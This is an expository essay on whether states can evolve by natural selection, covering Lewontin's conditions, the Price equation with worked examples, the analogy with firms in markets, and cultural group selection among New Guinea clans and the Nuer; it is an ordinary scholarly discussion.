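# Whether states can evolve by natural selection

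## What a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more successors than others because of traits they pass on. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals in 1859. Scholars of international politics have since applied the idea to states, meaning political units that govern a territory and conduct their own foreign policy. They argue, roughly, that states compete, the badly organised ones do not survive, and the survivors therefore come to share the habits that enabled them to survive. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who published the best-known version of this argument in 1979, modelled it on firms in a market.

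States seem poorly suited to evolution by natural selection. There are only about two hundred of them, most live much longer than the people who run them, and they seldom split or merge. A state can go centuries without giving rise to another. Whether selection can still act on states depends on what it requires, and biologists and philosophers have defined those requirements broadly enough to cover things other than organisms.

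### Three conditions

The most frequently cited list of conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to three. The members of the population must differ in form, workings or behaviour (variation). Different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to later generations (inheritance). The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold.

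The list doesn't mention genes. Lewontin remarked that the correlation could just as well come from culture, and that populations, species or communities could take the place of individual organisms. This is why the list can be applied to states. The list doesn't mention competition either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster than the other.

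Lewontin's 1970 wording requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this is too strict. Suppose height runs in families, and tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, but height makes no difference to success in the next. The population has grown taller even though nobody inherited any fitness. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. This matters a good deal for states, because their circumstances can change within a single state's lifetime. Mass conscript armies might save the states that have them in one century, and become more common as a result, even if they do nothing for those states in the next.

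Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, summarizes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members that is inherited and causes them to reproduce at different rates. A population that only loses its weaker members and gains no new ones does not meet this standard, though some philosophers would count it.

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from a rough notion of reproduction with three parts: a new individual appears, particular existing individuals are mainly responsible for it, and it is of the same kind as they are. Growth doesn't count, and neither does the appearance of something with no definite parents. A state that conquers its neighbour has therefore grown rather than reproduced. A province that secedes and sets up its own government looks more like offspring, but it raises the same difficulty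 as Godfrey-Smith's example of a buffalo herd that grows and then splits in two, where it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. He takes a permissive view, on which reproduction comes in many forms and degrees, and the form affects what kind of evolution can follow.

### Matters of degree

The other conditions also come in degrees. Two populations can both have inheritance even if one copies its traits almost perfectly and the other barely does, and we should expect them to evolve very differently. Godfrey-Smith's book therefore replaces the checklist with a set of measures and places each population in a space with an axis for each measure. Paradigm cases are in one corner, where selection works through many rounds of new variation and can build complex adaptations. Marginal cases are far from that corner, and in them selection may change the proportions of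 existing types without building any adaptations. For short, the two kinds of selection are called paradigm selection and minimal selection.

Fidelity of inheritance is the most familiar of the measures. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), a set of reviews that shares the book's title, explains that when fidelity is very low, copying mistakes destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate. States are unusual because they change very little from one year to the next, keeping the same borders, the same tax code and most of the same officials, but a revolution or a new constitution can change in a month what had stayed the same for generations.

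A second measure is how far a member's success depends on its own traits. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives chemical composition as an example of an intrinsic trait and being somebody's relative as an example of one that is not. Where success depends mostly on outside circumstances, the population changes much as it would by luck. A state that survives because its neighbours are weak, or because a great power has promised to defend it, survives largely for reasons other than its institutions. It is debatable whether mountainous terrain counts as a state's own trait. Godfrey-Smith thought that Darwinian models of culture become less applicable as power among people becomes more unequal. If the same is true of states, that counts against the theory, because few populations have members as unequal in power as China and Tuvalu.

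Evolution by natural selection also depends on how smooth the fitness landscape is. This landscape is a map on which each point is a possible combination of traits and the height shows how much success that combination brings. If the landscape is smooth, a small change in traits makes a small difference to success, and a population can climb step by step. On a rugged landscape, a population gets stuck on a low hill because every single step away leads down. The landscape for institutions may well be rugged. A professional tax service could strengthen a state that has working courts but merely enrich the collectors in a state that has none, so the two reforms would have to arrive together.

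Lewontin did not require competition for places, whereas *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of the populations that undergo paradigm selection. The two positions are compatible because they concern different cases. In unlimited broth, a slower-growing strain of bacteria shrinks as a proportion of the population while its numbers keep rising. One variant's gain pushes another out only where places are scarce. Land is scarce in this way for states, since governments claim nearly all of it and a new state has to form from the territory of an old one. Wealth is different because a state can grow rich without making its neighbour poorer.

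Abundance of variation also counts, and a population of two hundred can hold at most two hundred variants at a time.

These measures are relevant to an old dispute about whether selection can create anything. The botanist Hugo de Vries called it "only a sieve", because a variant has to exist before selection can preserve or eliminate it. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, distinguishes explaining why a trait is common from explaining how any member first came to have it, and holds that selection can help explain both. The reasoning is roughly that selection increases the number of members with a useful trait, so there are more members in which the next improvement can arise. This argument requires reproduction, though. If ill-adapted states die and nothing replaces them, the well-adapted ones become a larger share of the total but no more numerous, so the next improvement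 is no likelier than before.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself evolutionary theory in London, found an exact way of dividing change in a population between selection and everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is each member's value for some trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the average value between an earlier population and a later one. A member's relative fitness, w, is the number of its successors divided by the average number for the population. Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its successors. The selection term, the covariance Cov(w, z), is positive when members with high values of the trait leave more successors than average and negative when they leave fewer. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average difference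 between members and their successors, weighted by the members' fitness.

The later average is the average of w(z + Δz) over the earlier members. Because w averages 1, subtracting the earlier average leaves E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z, plus E(wΔz). This derivation requires no assumptions about genes or organisms. The link between ancestor and descendant can even be persistence, as Godfrey-Smith notes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, so a state that still exists at the end of a century can count as its own descendant.

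In a hypothetical population of 200 states, half have some trait A and half lack it. Over a century, 4% of the A states and 10% of the others vanish, and no new states replace them. That leaves 96 states with A and 90 without, so A's share rises from 50% to 96/186, or 51.6%. In the equation, A states have the value 1 and the others 0. Average survival is 0.93, so relative fitness is 0.96/0.93 = 1.032 for A states and 0.90/0.93 = 0.968 for the rest. The selection term is 0.5 × 1.032 − 0.5 = 0.016. Because the survivors keep their type, the transmission term is zero, and selection accounts for the whole change of 1.6 percentage points.

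If a fifth of the survivors of each type now switch to the other, A keeps about 77 of its 96 states and gains 18, so its share falls back to about 51.0%. The selection term is unchanged, but the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 1.032 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.968 × 0.2 = −0.0065. This cancels two-fifths of the gain from selection, even though both types switched at the same rate.

Uneven switching has a much larger effect. Suppose that no A state gives up the trait and a fifth of the surviving others adopt it, perhaps because their governments have studied the A states and liked what they saw. A's share then rises to 61.3%. Selection still contributes 1.6 percentage points, and horizontal copying, in which existing states adopt a trait from other existing states, contributes 9.7. If instead a fifth of the A states drop the trait and only a tenth of the others adopt it, A's share falls to 46.1% even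 though A states survive better. Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, constructed a case in which the two terms cancel exactly. In a population of twelve individuals who differ in wealth, the richest leave the most offspring and the poorest the fewest, and wealth is strongly heritable, but children tend to end up a little poorer than their parents, so the distribution of wealth stays the same in the next generation.

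The spread of a trait does not by itself show selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, demonstrated this with simulated populations of 1,000 singers over twenty generations, in which each singer learned from five in the generation before. In one run, learners preferred singers with simpler, more predictable songs. In another, they chose their teachers at random but tended to simplify whatever they heard. In a third, they preferred singers of complicated songs but then forgot the difficult parts. Songs grew simpler in all three runs, along almost identical curves, but selection caused the trend only in the first. It played no part in the second and worked against the trend in the third.

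Biologists can usually ignore the transmission term, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are not directed at a goal. Governments, however, make changes deliberately. When a finance ministry adopts a central bank because it has read about those in other countries, the change belongs in the transmission term, as does nearly every other change a state's leaders choose to make while the state survives. A population can therefore evolve a great deal with little or no selection. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, account for this by treating the populations that selection changes as one class within a wider class, in which the earlier mix of types largely explains the later mix, whatever process connects them.

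Some critics dismiss the equation as empty. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to a plan to win a football match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing but values it as a definition of selection. It is also useful for studying states, because it requires anyone who invokes selection to say how many states died, which ones, and how the survivors changed.

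Lewontin stressed that the rates of births and deaths limit how fast evolution can go. At the death rates in the example, and with no switching, A would need about thirty-four centuries to go from half of all states to nine-tenths, and only about twenty-eight states would remain by then. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA multiply. With a certain inhibitor present, a mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. If both grew freely at those rates, the mutant would go from half of the strands to nine-tenths in about twelve minutes.

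### Chance

Fitness, in the sense that matters for explanation, is expected success, meaning the success a variant would have on average if history could run many times. Actual success varies around that average. Drift is change in the mix of traits due to chance. It is strongest in small populations, for the same reason that ten coin tosses often give seven heads but a thousand tosses almost never give seven hundred.

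Take the invented states again, and let each face its 4% or 10% risk of death independently of the others. In about 6% of centuries, A states would die in equal or greater numbers than the rest, and an observer would see no advantage in A at all. With only twenty states, ten of each type, the figure is 49%, mostly because both types would often lose the same small number. The assumption of independence flatters selection, too. Real states tend to fall in clusters, several in one war, and a single throw of the dice that decides the fate of five states leaves more to luck than five separate throws. (In a population of fewer than ten, luck alone can carry a useless trait to every member.)

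A trait can also spread without helping its bearers survive. Suppose that rich states survive better than poor ones, and that rich states also happen to have upper houses of parliament. Upper houses will spread, and having one will covary positively with survival, even if upper houses do nothing to cause it. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Refining the statistics doesn't entirely remove the problem. Gardner removes chance by averaging each member's fitness over all its possible futures, but states with upper houses would still have a higher average because they are rich. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith puts the word "causes" into the definition, so that selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait helped to produce the differences in success. That seems right, but it is hard for historians to show that a trait meets this condition, because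 they cannot replay history without the upper houses.

### Selection between groups and within them

A state is also a group of people, and selection can act on the people within groups while it acts on the groups themselves. The Price equation describes both. If z is the proportion of some type of person in each group, the covariance term measures selection between groups. *The Price Equation Program* (Frank, 2018) shows that the remaining term can represent selection among individuals within groups.

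Imagine two tribes of equal size. In one, 80% of the people will fight for the tribe, and in the other, 20% will. The tribe with more fighters grows by a fifth while the other shrinks by a fifth, but fighting is dangerous, so the share of fighters within each tribe falls by five percentage points. Selection between the tribes adds six points to the overall share of fighters, and selection within them subtracts five. The overall share therefore rises from 50% to 51%, even though the share in each tribe fell.

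That result depended on a large difference between the tribes. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* gives the general condition that a trait that harms individuals but benefits their group can spread if the ratio of harm to benefit is smaller than the share of variation that lies between groups. This share is high when people are alike within groups and the groups differ from one another. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework* measures it for 44 farming practices among Californian wine growers. The share is probably high for states, since common laws, schools and languages make citizens more alike.

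States turn over slowly, which weakens selection among them. Lewontin expected selection among whole populations to be weaker than selection among individuals in nearly every case, because a population usually outlives many of its members. His best counter-example is the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control its rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. In later years, virus from the wild was milder, even in laboratory rabbits that had built up no resistance. Mildness gives a virus no advantage within a single rabbit. But mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and do not bite dead ones, so a deadly strain tends to die out with its host. The viruses in each rabbit form a group, and these groups die fast enough for selection between them to outweigh selection within them. States last far longer than the parties, ministries and firms inside them,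 so whatever helps those flourish has plenty of time to spread before it harms the state.

Selection among people also underlies a separate claim, that evolved human psychology shapes foreign policy. Garlick (2025) argues for this in *Evolution in International Relations*, citing the role of emotion in decisions, the pull of status, and the tendency of groups to cooperate internally when they face rivals. He calls Waltz's use of natural selection loose, and he distinguishes his project from social Darwinism, which twisted Darwin's ideas into a defence of white European superiority. Garlick could be right even if no state had ever died. But his argument does little to support the idea that selection shapes states, because a psychology that all peoples share does not vary between states and so cannot explain why some outlast others.

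## Firms in a market, the model for the argument about states

Waltz could compare states to firms because economists had already turned to natural selection to address a problem in their own theory. By the 1940s there was plenty of evidence that businesses did not calculate how to maximize profit, as the textbooks assumed. Managers had other aims, several people took part in each decision, and few firms knew enough about their costs and customers to make the calculation. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces how the economists' solution became a theory of states about thirty years later.

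### Firms that need not calculate

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed keeping most of the textbook predictions but dropping the assumption that businessmen calculate how to maximise profit. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) traces his interest in uncertainty to military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. When the future is uncertain, each choice has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap, so no rule for choosing can guarantee the largest profit. But a firm needs only some profit to survive, and it gets this by doing better than its actual competitors, whatever its reasons for acting as it does.

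Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers. Economists can likewise predict the effect of a rise in wages, even if every employer truthfully tells a survey that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that use less labour will have lower costs and fail less often, so the average firm will come to use less labour. In the Price equation, all of this change belongs to the selection term.

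Stephen Enke illustrated the point with houseflies in 1951, since nobody thinks the flies inside a warm house on a cold night are cleverer than the ones dying outside. He also went further than Alchian, claiming that under active competition only firms at or near their best possible position survive in the long run, whether they got there by skill or luck (quoted in Luo 2009, *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*). In 1953 Milton Friedman used this reasoning to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximize profits. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they did, because a firm whose habits happen to match profit maximization earns the means to expand, and a firm whose habits don't will shrink unless somebody outside keeps it going.

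Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's, since a firm can beat its actual rivals without being close to the best. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that where firms have market power, the maximizers may not be the most likely to survive. Suppose two firms each earn 10. One floods the market, which cuts its own profit to 7 and its rival's to 3. If a bad year then costs each of them 5, the spiteful firm survives and its rival fails, even though the rival maximized its profit in the circumstances. This works only where one competitor is large enough to hurt another, which is true of great powers but not of wheat farmers.

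Luo's own model supports Enke and Friedman, but only under strict conditions. One new firm enters in each period, whether or not entry is profitable, picks its output at random and never changes it. It leaves once its losses have used up its wealth. If each firm is tiny compared with the market, entry is cheap and the process runs for long enough, the survivors will almost certainly be firms that picked an output very close to their most profitable one and had the best technology and the most favourable demand.

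Firms in this model inherit nothing from earlier firms. Each entrant is drawn at random from the same range of possibilities, and selection finds the best output because a single number is easy to hit by chance. If success depended on getting thirty independent yes-or-no choices right, only about one entrant in a billion would succeed. A market with endless entrants can find good answers to simple problems this way, but a population of two hundred states with few newcomers cannot be relied on to do so.

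Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand. (The standard formula gives closer to eighty and eight.) These pairs last by luck, since the game involves no skill. A firm's survival for a century is therefore not evidence of good management until we know how many firms started out and what risks they ran. The same caution applies to old states such as France.

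### From firms to states

Realists, who explain international politics by states' pursuit of power or security, were in a similar position by the 1970s. Hans Morgenthau had traced power politics to a lust for power in human nature, and a growing number of scholars doubted that governments were unified or rational enough to pursue any policy consistently. Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) did not depend on a human lust for power or on rational leaders. The book cites none of the three economists, as Rendall points out, but their reasoning is easy to recognise in it.

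Waltz gave two mechanisms by which states come to resemble one another. The first, competition, is selection. States tend to survive and prosper if they put expedience before ideology, depend little on others and avoid deals that would help their partners more than themselves, and the rest "fall by the wayside". The second, socialization, is horizontal copying, in which states imitate the successful ones. It could continue even if no state ever died, provided that governments noticed which states were doing well.

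Alchian's theory contained the same mixture. He described imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. He also noted that clumsy imitators innovate by accident, much as copying errors produce mutations. But imitation is a poor match for heredity, because a shop that copies a rival's pricing rule becomes more like the rival and less like its own past self, which is the reverse of what inheritance does. Rendall avoids this problem by saying that social organisms can reproduce either by "having babies", as when a firm sets up a subsidiary, or by "having students", meaning others who copy them. Counting students as offspring is sensible if the population consists of practices. If it consists of firms or states, the students are existing members that have changed, and their change belongs in the transmission term of the Price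 equation.

Most of Waltz's successors dropped selection and assumed that states seek security rationally, which Rendall thinks was a loss. In 416 BC the island of Melos refused to submit to Athens, which then destroyed it. This case counts against John Mearsheimer's view that states are rational seekers of security, but not against Waltz, who expected only that imprudent states would suffer. But Waltz's version requires states to suffer often enough to matter. Few states die nowadays, and Waltz later put more weight on how they rise and fall in rank.

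### How well firms meet the conditions

If selection works anywhere outside biology, it should work on firms, which are more numerous and shorter-lived than states. Firms vary, and *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* describes lasting differences in their performance as a robust finding.

Turnover is also high. In the United Kingdom in 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics, new businesses made up about 11% of all active ones, and nearly as many closed. At that rate, about as many firms are founded in nine years as exist at any one time. Selection is weaker than these figures suggest, because the closures include profitable businesses, such as a plumber's that closes when he retires. Many of the firms that close are also only a year or two old and have had no time to leave successors.

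Differential reproduction is harder to find. If the market rewards efficiency as the theory requires, low-cost firms should grow faster than high-cost ones. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* reports that studies of firm growth don't support this prediction. Their results fit better with Gibrat's law, which says that a firm's percentage growth is unrelated to its size and looks largely random. An efficient firm may be more profitable than its rivals for years without taking over much of the market. Selection could still act through firms closing, but Friedman's argument also relied on efficient firms expanding.

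The economist Edith Penrose doubted from the start that competition among firms was fierce enough for natural selection. Organisms produce more young than can survive, so some must die however well adapted they all are. In a 1952 article, Penrose objected that nothing in the way firms reproduce ensures that "more firms would constantly be created than can survive". In real markets, new firms keep appearing largely because people hope for a profit, but the evolutionary account was meant to work without assuming that motive. Luo's model has the same gap, since it assumes that a new firm enters in every period without explaining why.

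The closure figures suggest that there are plenty of entrants, since industries that attract many new firms also tend to lose many. So Penrose's objection weakens the claim that selection makes motives unnecessary more than the claim that firms face selection. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, shows that Penrose also had a political worry, that comparing business to nature makes its results look inevitable and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. Penrose's article quoted John D. Rockefeller, who likened the growth of a large business to breeding a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it. (In the 1990s she spoke well of evolutionary economics.) The worry is more serious for states, whose "sacrificed buds" are conquered peoples, but it is no reason to think the theory false.

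Her original objection is much harder to answer for states. Hardly anyone founds a state hoping for a better return than existing states offer, and no steady supply of new states replaces those that fail.

In the best-known account of what firms inherit, the 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm's routines act as its genes. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as setting prices, ordering stock or deciding how much to spend on research. Routines outlast the people who carry them out, so a firm tends to behave next year as it did this year. A profitable firm reinvests its earnings and runs more factories or shops by the same routines, which then account for a larger share of the industry. A firm with disappointing profits looks for new routines, by experimenting or copying. Luo describes one of their models,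 in which firms face fixed prices, have access to the same technology, and end up behaving as if they maximized profits.

This partly answers Penrose, because growing firms can crowd a market even if no new firm appears. It also means counting copies of a routine instead of firms. When a supermarket chain opens its hundredth branch, the chain has only grown, but there is one more copy of its way of running a shop. The account still depends on firms with better routines growing faster, which the evidence on growth fails to support. Other models do not favour profit maximizers at all. In one that Luo mentions, by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, the surviving firms are not maximizers, roughly because a firm that pays its owners as much as it can keeps too little in reserve for a run of bad years.

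### How much selection a market supplies

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, accepts that firms compete and that incompetent ones go bust, but denies that this produces much evolution. He is answering Perry Metzger's claim that there will be selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asks how much pressure there will be. Starting from the Price equation, he argues that competition and scarcity don't guarantee that a trait will covary with reproduction, or that offspring will inherit the gains from selection.

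He then considers how closely a spin-off resembles its parent company. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, such as the chief executive, who cannot be copied into the spin-off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, then the effects of selection from more than four generations ago have been lost.

A hypothetical example shows how severe this limit is. Suppose that selection moves the average firm by one unit in each generation, and that offspring keep half of whatever distinguishes their parents from firms in general. Each generation then starts with only half of the gains made so far, so the total levels off at two units, however long the process runs. If offspring keep 90%, the limit is ten units, and if they keep 99%, it is a hundred. DNA is copied far more accurately than in any of these cases, with about one error per hundred million letters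 in each generation.

Firms have also had little time to evolve. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can a second gene that depends on it start to spread. He estimates that even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they would be at most ten generations into this process. He measures generations by the share of the population that is newly created. At the British rate of 11% a year, one generation takes about nine years, and 768 generations would take about 7,000 years.

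Scarcity can halt evolution. Yudkowsky imagines tiny self-copying machines that consume the whole Earth. With no material left to build new ones, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun dies. For evolution to continue, members of the population have to keep dying in large numbers to make room for new ones. The same is true of states, for which land is the scarce material.

The last step is to estimate how much selection contributes to a company's complicated features. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options. If half of all new firms fail, survival supplies one bit, and if fifteen in sixteen fail, it supplies four. Getting twenty yes-or-no features right through a single round of failures would take a death rate of about 999,999 in a million. A modern company's accounts department or supply chain would take hundreds or thousands of bits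 to describe. People supplied nearly all of those bits when they designed it, and bankruptcy then added a handful. On this reckoning, most of what firms are like comes from deliberate choice, though selection explains a little about which of them are still trading.

Yudkowsky ends with the conditions under which selection can build complex adaptations:

- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
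- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent births, amounting to a significant share of the breeding population
- all of the above through many rounds

These are roughly the conditions for paradigm selection. Firms clearly meet the conditions on variation and births, but they fall well short on accurate inheritance and the number of rounds. The evidence on growth also casts doubt on the lasting correlation.

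Readers who commented on the essay thought Yudkowsky had picked the wrong unit. One cited Eric Beinhocker's *Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan, in a broad sense, as the thing that evolves. A plan can pass to hundreds of firms without any firm having offspring, so it can go through many more rounds than the firms do. Another reader doubted that plans copy accurately, since people's ideas of them are fuzzy. A third pointed out that companies pass on documents and computer programs, which are digital. All three have a point, but although software copies perfectly, whether it helps the firm that adopts it depends on staff and customers who do not come with it. A manager who adopts a plan because it looks promising is also making a deliberate choice, whatever we take the unit to be.

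A different comment accepts the argument about complexity but denies that only complexity matters. Suppose people build self-copying machines with a circuit that stops the copying after a while, and a fault leaves one machine without the circuit. That machine's descendants multiply without limit. Selection has acted once, on a single broken part, and has built nothing, but the result could be catastrophic.

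The comment correctly describes what minimal selection can do. If firms of some type start with 1% of a market's sales and grow 10% a year faster than the rest, they will have half of all sales in about 48 years, even if nobody improves on their methods. This requires a variant that already exists, room for it to expand, and an advantage that lasts for decades. States rarely outgrow one another that fast except by conquest, so minimal selection among them depends mainly on how often states cease to exist and what replaces them.

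## Small societies in New Guinea that split and died out

Small farming societies turn over more slowly than firms but pass on much more of what makes them distinctive, because children who grow up in one learn its language, marriage rules and duties in war before they have any say in the matter. Few political units come closer to meeting all of Lewontin's conditions than the clans of New Guinea. Before colonial governments suppressed warfare, these clans of a few hundred people fought their neighbours for land. Some broke up, while others grew and split in two.

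### How often clans died

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, asked whether clans died often enough for selection among them to matter. Cultural group selection is the hypothesis that customs spread because groups that have them outlast or outgrow groups that don't. The evidence came from ethnographies, written by anthropologists who had lived with a people and pieced together what had become of each clan. Mervyn Meggitt's work on the Mae Enga was among the strongest, and others covered the Maring, the Mendi and the Fore.

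A clan counted as extinct when it stopped existing as a group, even if most of its members were still alive. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin writes that this usually happened when a clan lost a war with a neighbour and most of its people scattered to other clans where they had relatives. War was still deadly, and Meggitt estimated that it killed 35% of Mae Enga men.

According to Turchin's summary, about 18% of Mae Enga clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. Across the New Guinean peoples in the sample, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Such rates are rough, because if an anthropologist follows eight clans for ten years, one extinction gives a rate of 31% per generation and no extinctions give a rate of zero.

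Most new clans formed when an old clan outgrew its land or its members quarreled, and some of them split off, taking the clan's customs with them. This matters as much to selection among clans as the death rate does. If people from many clans had founded each new one together, it would have started with a mixture of customs, and the differences between clans would have shrunk with every founding.

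Soltis and colleagues estimated from these rates that a custom that benefits the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a population of groups. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. It assumes that clans without the custom die out at the median rate, that clans with it never die out, and that all surviving clans are equally likely to split and replace those lost. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a fifth each generation. That ratio must rise 81-fold for the custom to spread from a tenth of all clans to nine-tenths, which takes 24 generations, or 600 years. It takes about 1,040 years with a death rate of 10%, and about 6,800 with the lowest rate in the sample.

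The calculation overstates how fast selection works, because it assumes that every extinction results from the lack of one custom. Clans also die out because they are small or because an ally fails to turn up. If the custom only halved a clan's risk of extinction, the estimate would rise from 600 years to about 1,150. That is still far faster than anything in the hypothetical population of 200 states, where a trait took 3,400 years to spread from half of the population to nine-tenths. Among clans dying out at the median rate, the same spread takes 300 years in the favourable case, and the number of clans doesn't fall, because the survivors keep splitting.

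At the median rate, a population of clans replaces itself about once in 150 years, so selection among clans cannot explain a change that takes two or three lifetimes. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016), find the estimate consistent with the gradual growth of societies over the past ten thousand years. If customs had to spread one after another, each building on the last, ten or twenty could have spread in that period. Several can spread at once, but a complex institution whose parts depend on one another would take much of that time.

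### Why the losers' customs disappear

When a beaten clan's refugees join other clans, they bring their genes and customs with them. Enough mixing would make all clans alike, leaving no differences for selection to act on. This is a serious problem for genes, since each of a refugee's children inherits half her genes wherever they grow up. It is less of a problem for customs, because children can learn them from anyone and mostly learn what the people around them do.

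If 20 refugees who share one custom join a clan of 100 people who share another, the refugees' custom starts with 17% of the combined group. If each child copied one adult at random, that share would stay about the same, and a few more waves of refugees would make the clan less distinct. If each child instead looks at three adults and does what most of them do, the refugees' custom disappears within three generations, even though their descendants remain in the clan. Its share falls to 7% in the first generation, 1.6% in the second and less than 0.1% in the third.

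Richerson and colleagues list further reasons why groups stay different. Neighbours may punish anybody who breaks with custom. Some customs benefit people only if everyone else follows them too, as with driving on the left. People use dialect and dress to tell whom to imitate. Outsiders find institutions hard to copy because they can't see all the parts working together and can't try out an institution, such as a way of settling feuds, on their own.

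### Measuring how far neighbours differ

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural with genetic differences between groups using FST, a measure from population genetics. FST is the share of total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 when two groups contain the same mix of types, and 1 when everyone within each group is the same type but the two groups are of different types. For the two imaginary tribes in which 80% and 20% of people would fight, the variance between the tribes is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so FST is 0.36.

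Richerson and colleagues use FST to restate the condition for a custom to spread when it helps the group but harms the individuals who follow it:

group benefit / individual cost > (1 − FST) / FST

The benefit here is what remains after subtracting the cost. At an FST of 0.36, a benefit of 1.8 times the cost is enough. The benefit has to be 19 times the cost at an FST of 0.05 and 199 times at 0.005.

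Bell and his colleagues took their cultural figures from the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask people in many countries the same questions, and their genetic figures from an earlier compilation by Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and others. For neighbouring groups that might compete, cultural FST was about ten times genetic FST. As the numbers above show, a factor of ten can be the difference between a plausible benefit and an absurd one. Bell and his colleagues add that their estimates of cultural variation are probably too low, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*. Some pairs of countries differ greatly on particular questions. Richerson and colleagues report an FST of 0.61 between Saudi Arabia and Lebanon on the role of clergy in politics, though only 0.04 among four provinces of Pakistan on the role of sharia.

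The anthropologists Agustín Fuentes and Marc Kissel object that a survey answer isn't like a gene, because it depends on the language of the question and on what is happening at the time. That weakens the comparison with genes more than the condition, which holds for any measurable trait. But opinions are poor evidence about the traits that decide wars. Ruth Mace and Antonio Silva, who also study human behaviour in evolutionary terms, point out that a large difference between countries in attitudes to abortion is weak evidence of how well their people cooperate.

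The same measure exposes a weakness in the New Guinea case. Turchin, who models the growth of large states, stresses that most of the fighting took place between clans of the same people. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages. Clans there often died out, but whole language groups, which differed much more from one another, seldom did. When one Enga clan destroyed another, an Enga clan with Enga customs took over the land, so the new occupants differed little from the old ones.

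Turchin uses this to explain why people in New Guinea, who have farmed for almost as long as those in the Fertile Crescent, formed no large states despite constant war. Mountains and thick forest kept the fighting local. On the Eurasian steppe, Iranian, then Turkic and Mongol, and later Russian speakers spread over thousands of kilometres and displaced the languages before them. The number of languages in New Guinea is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a thousand languages could also persist if new ones formed as fast as old ones died. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years depends on clans differing in customs that affect their survival, and clans of one people may differ mainly in size and luck.

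### The Nuer and the Dinka

In the early nineteenth century, Nuer and Dinka herders lived side by side on the grasslands of the upper Nile, in what is now South Sudan. They kept similar cattle, used similar weapons and spoke related languages, but their customs differed. By about 1890 the Nuer had roughly quadrupled their territory, largely by taking land from the Dinka.

Raymond Kelly's *The Nuer Conquest* (1985) attributes Nuer expansion into Dinka territory to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives the bride's. Nuer families expected more cattle than Dinka families did, so they kept larger herds, needed more pasture, and always had a reason to raid. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had earlier credited the Nuer descent system. Nuer traced kinship through the male line over a wide area, so local groups that feuded could still combine against outsiders, and they tended to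 outnumber the Dinka they attacked.

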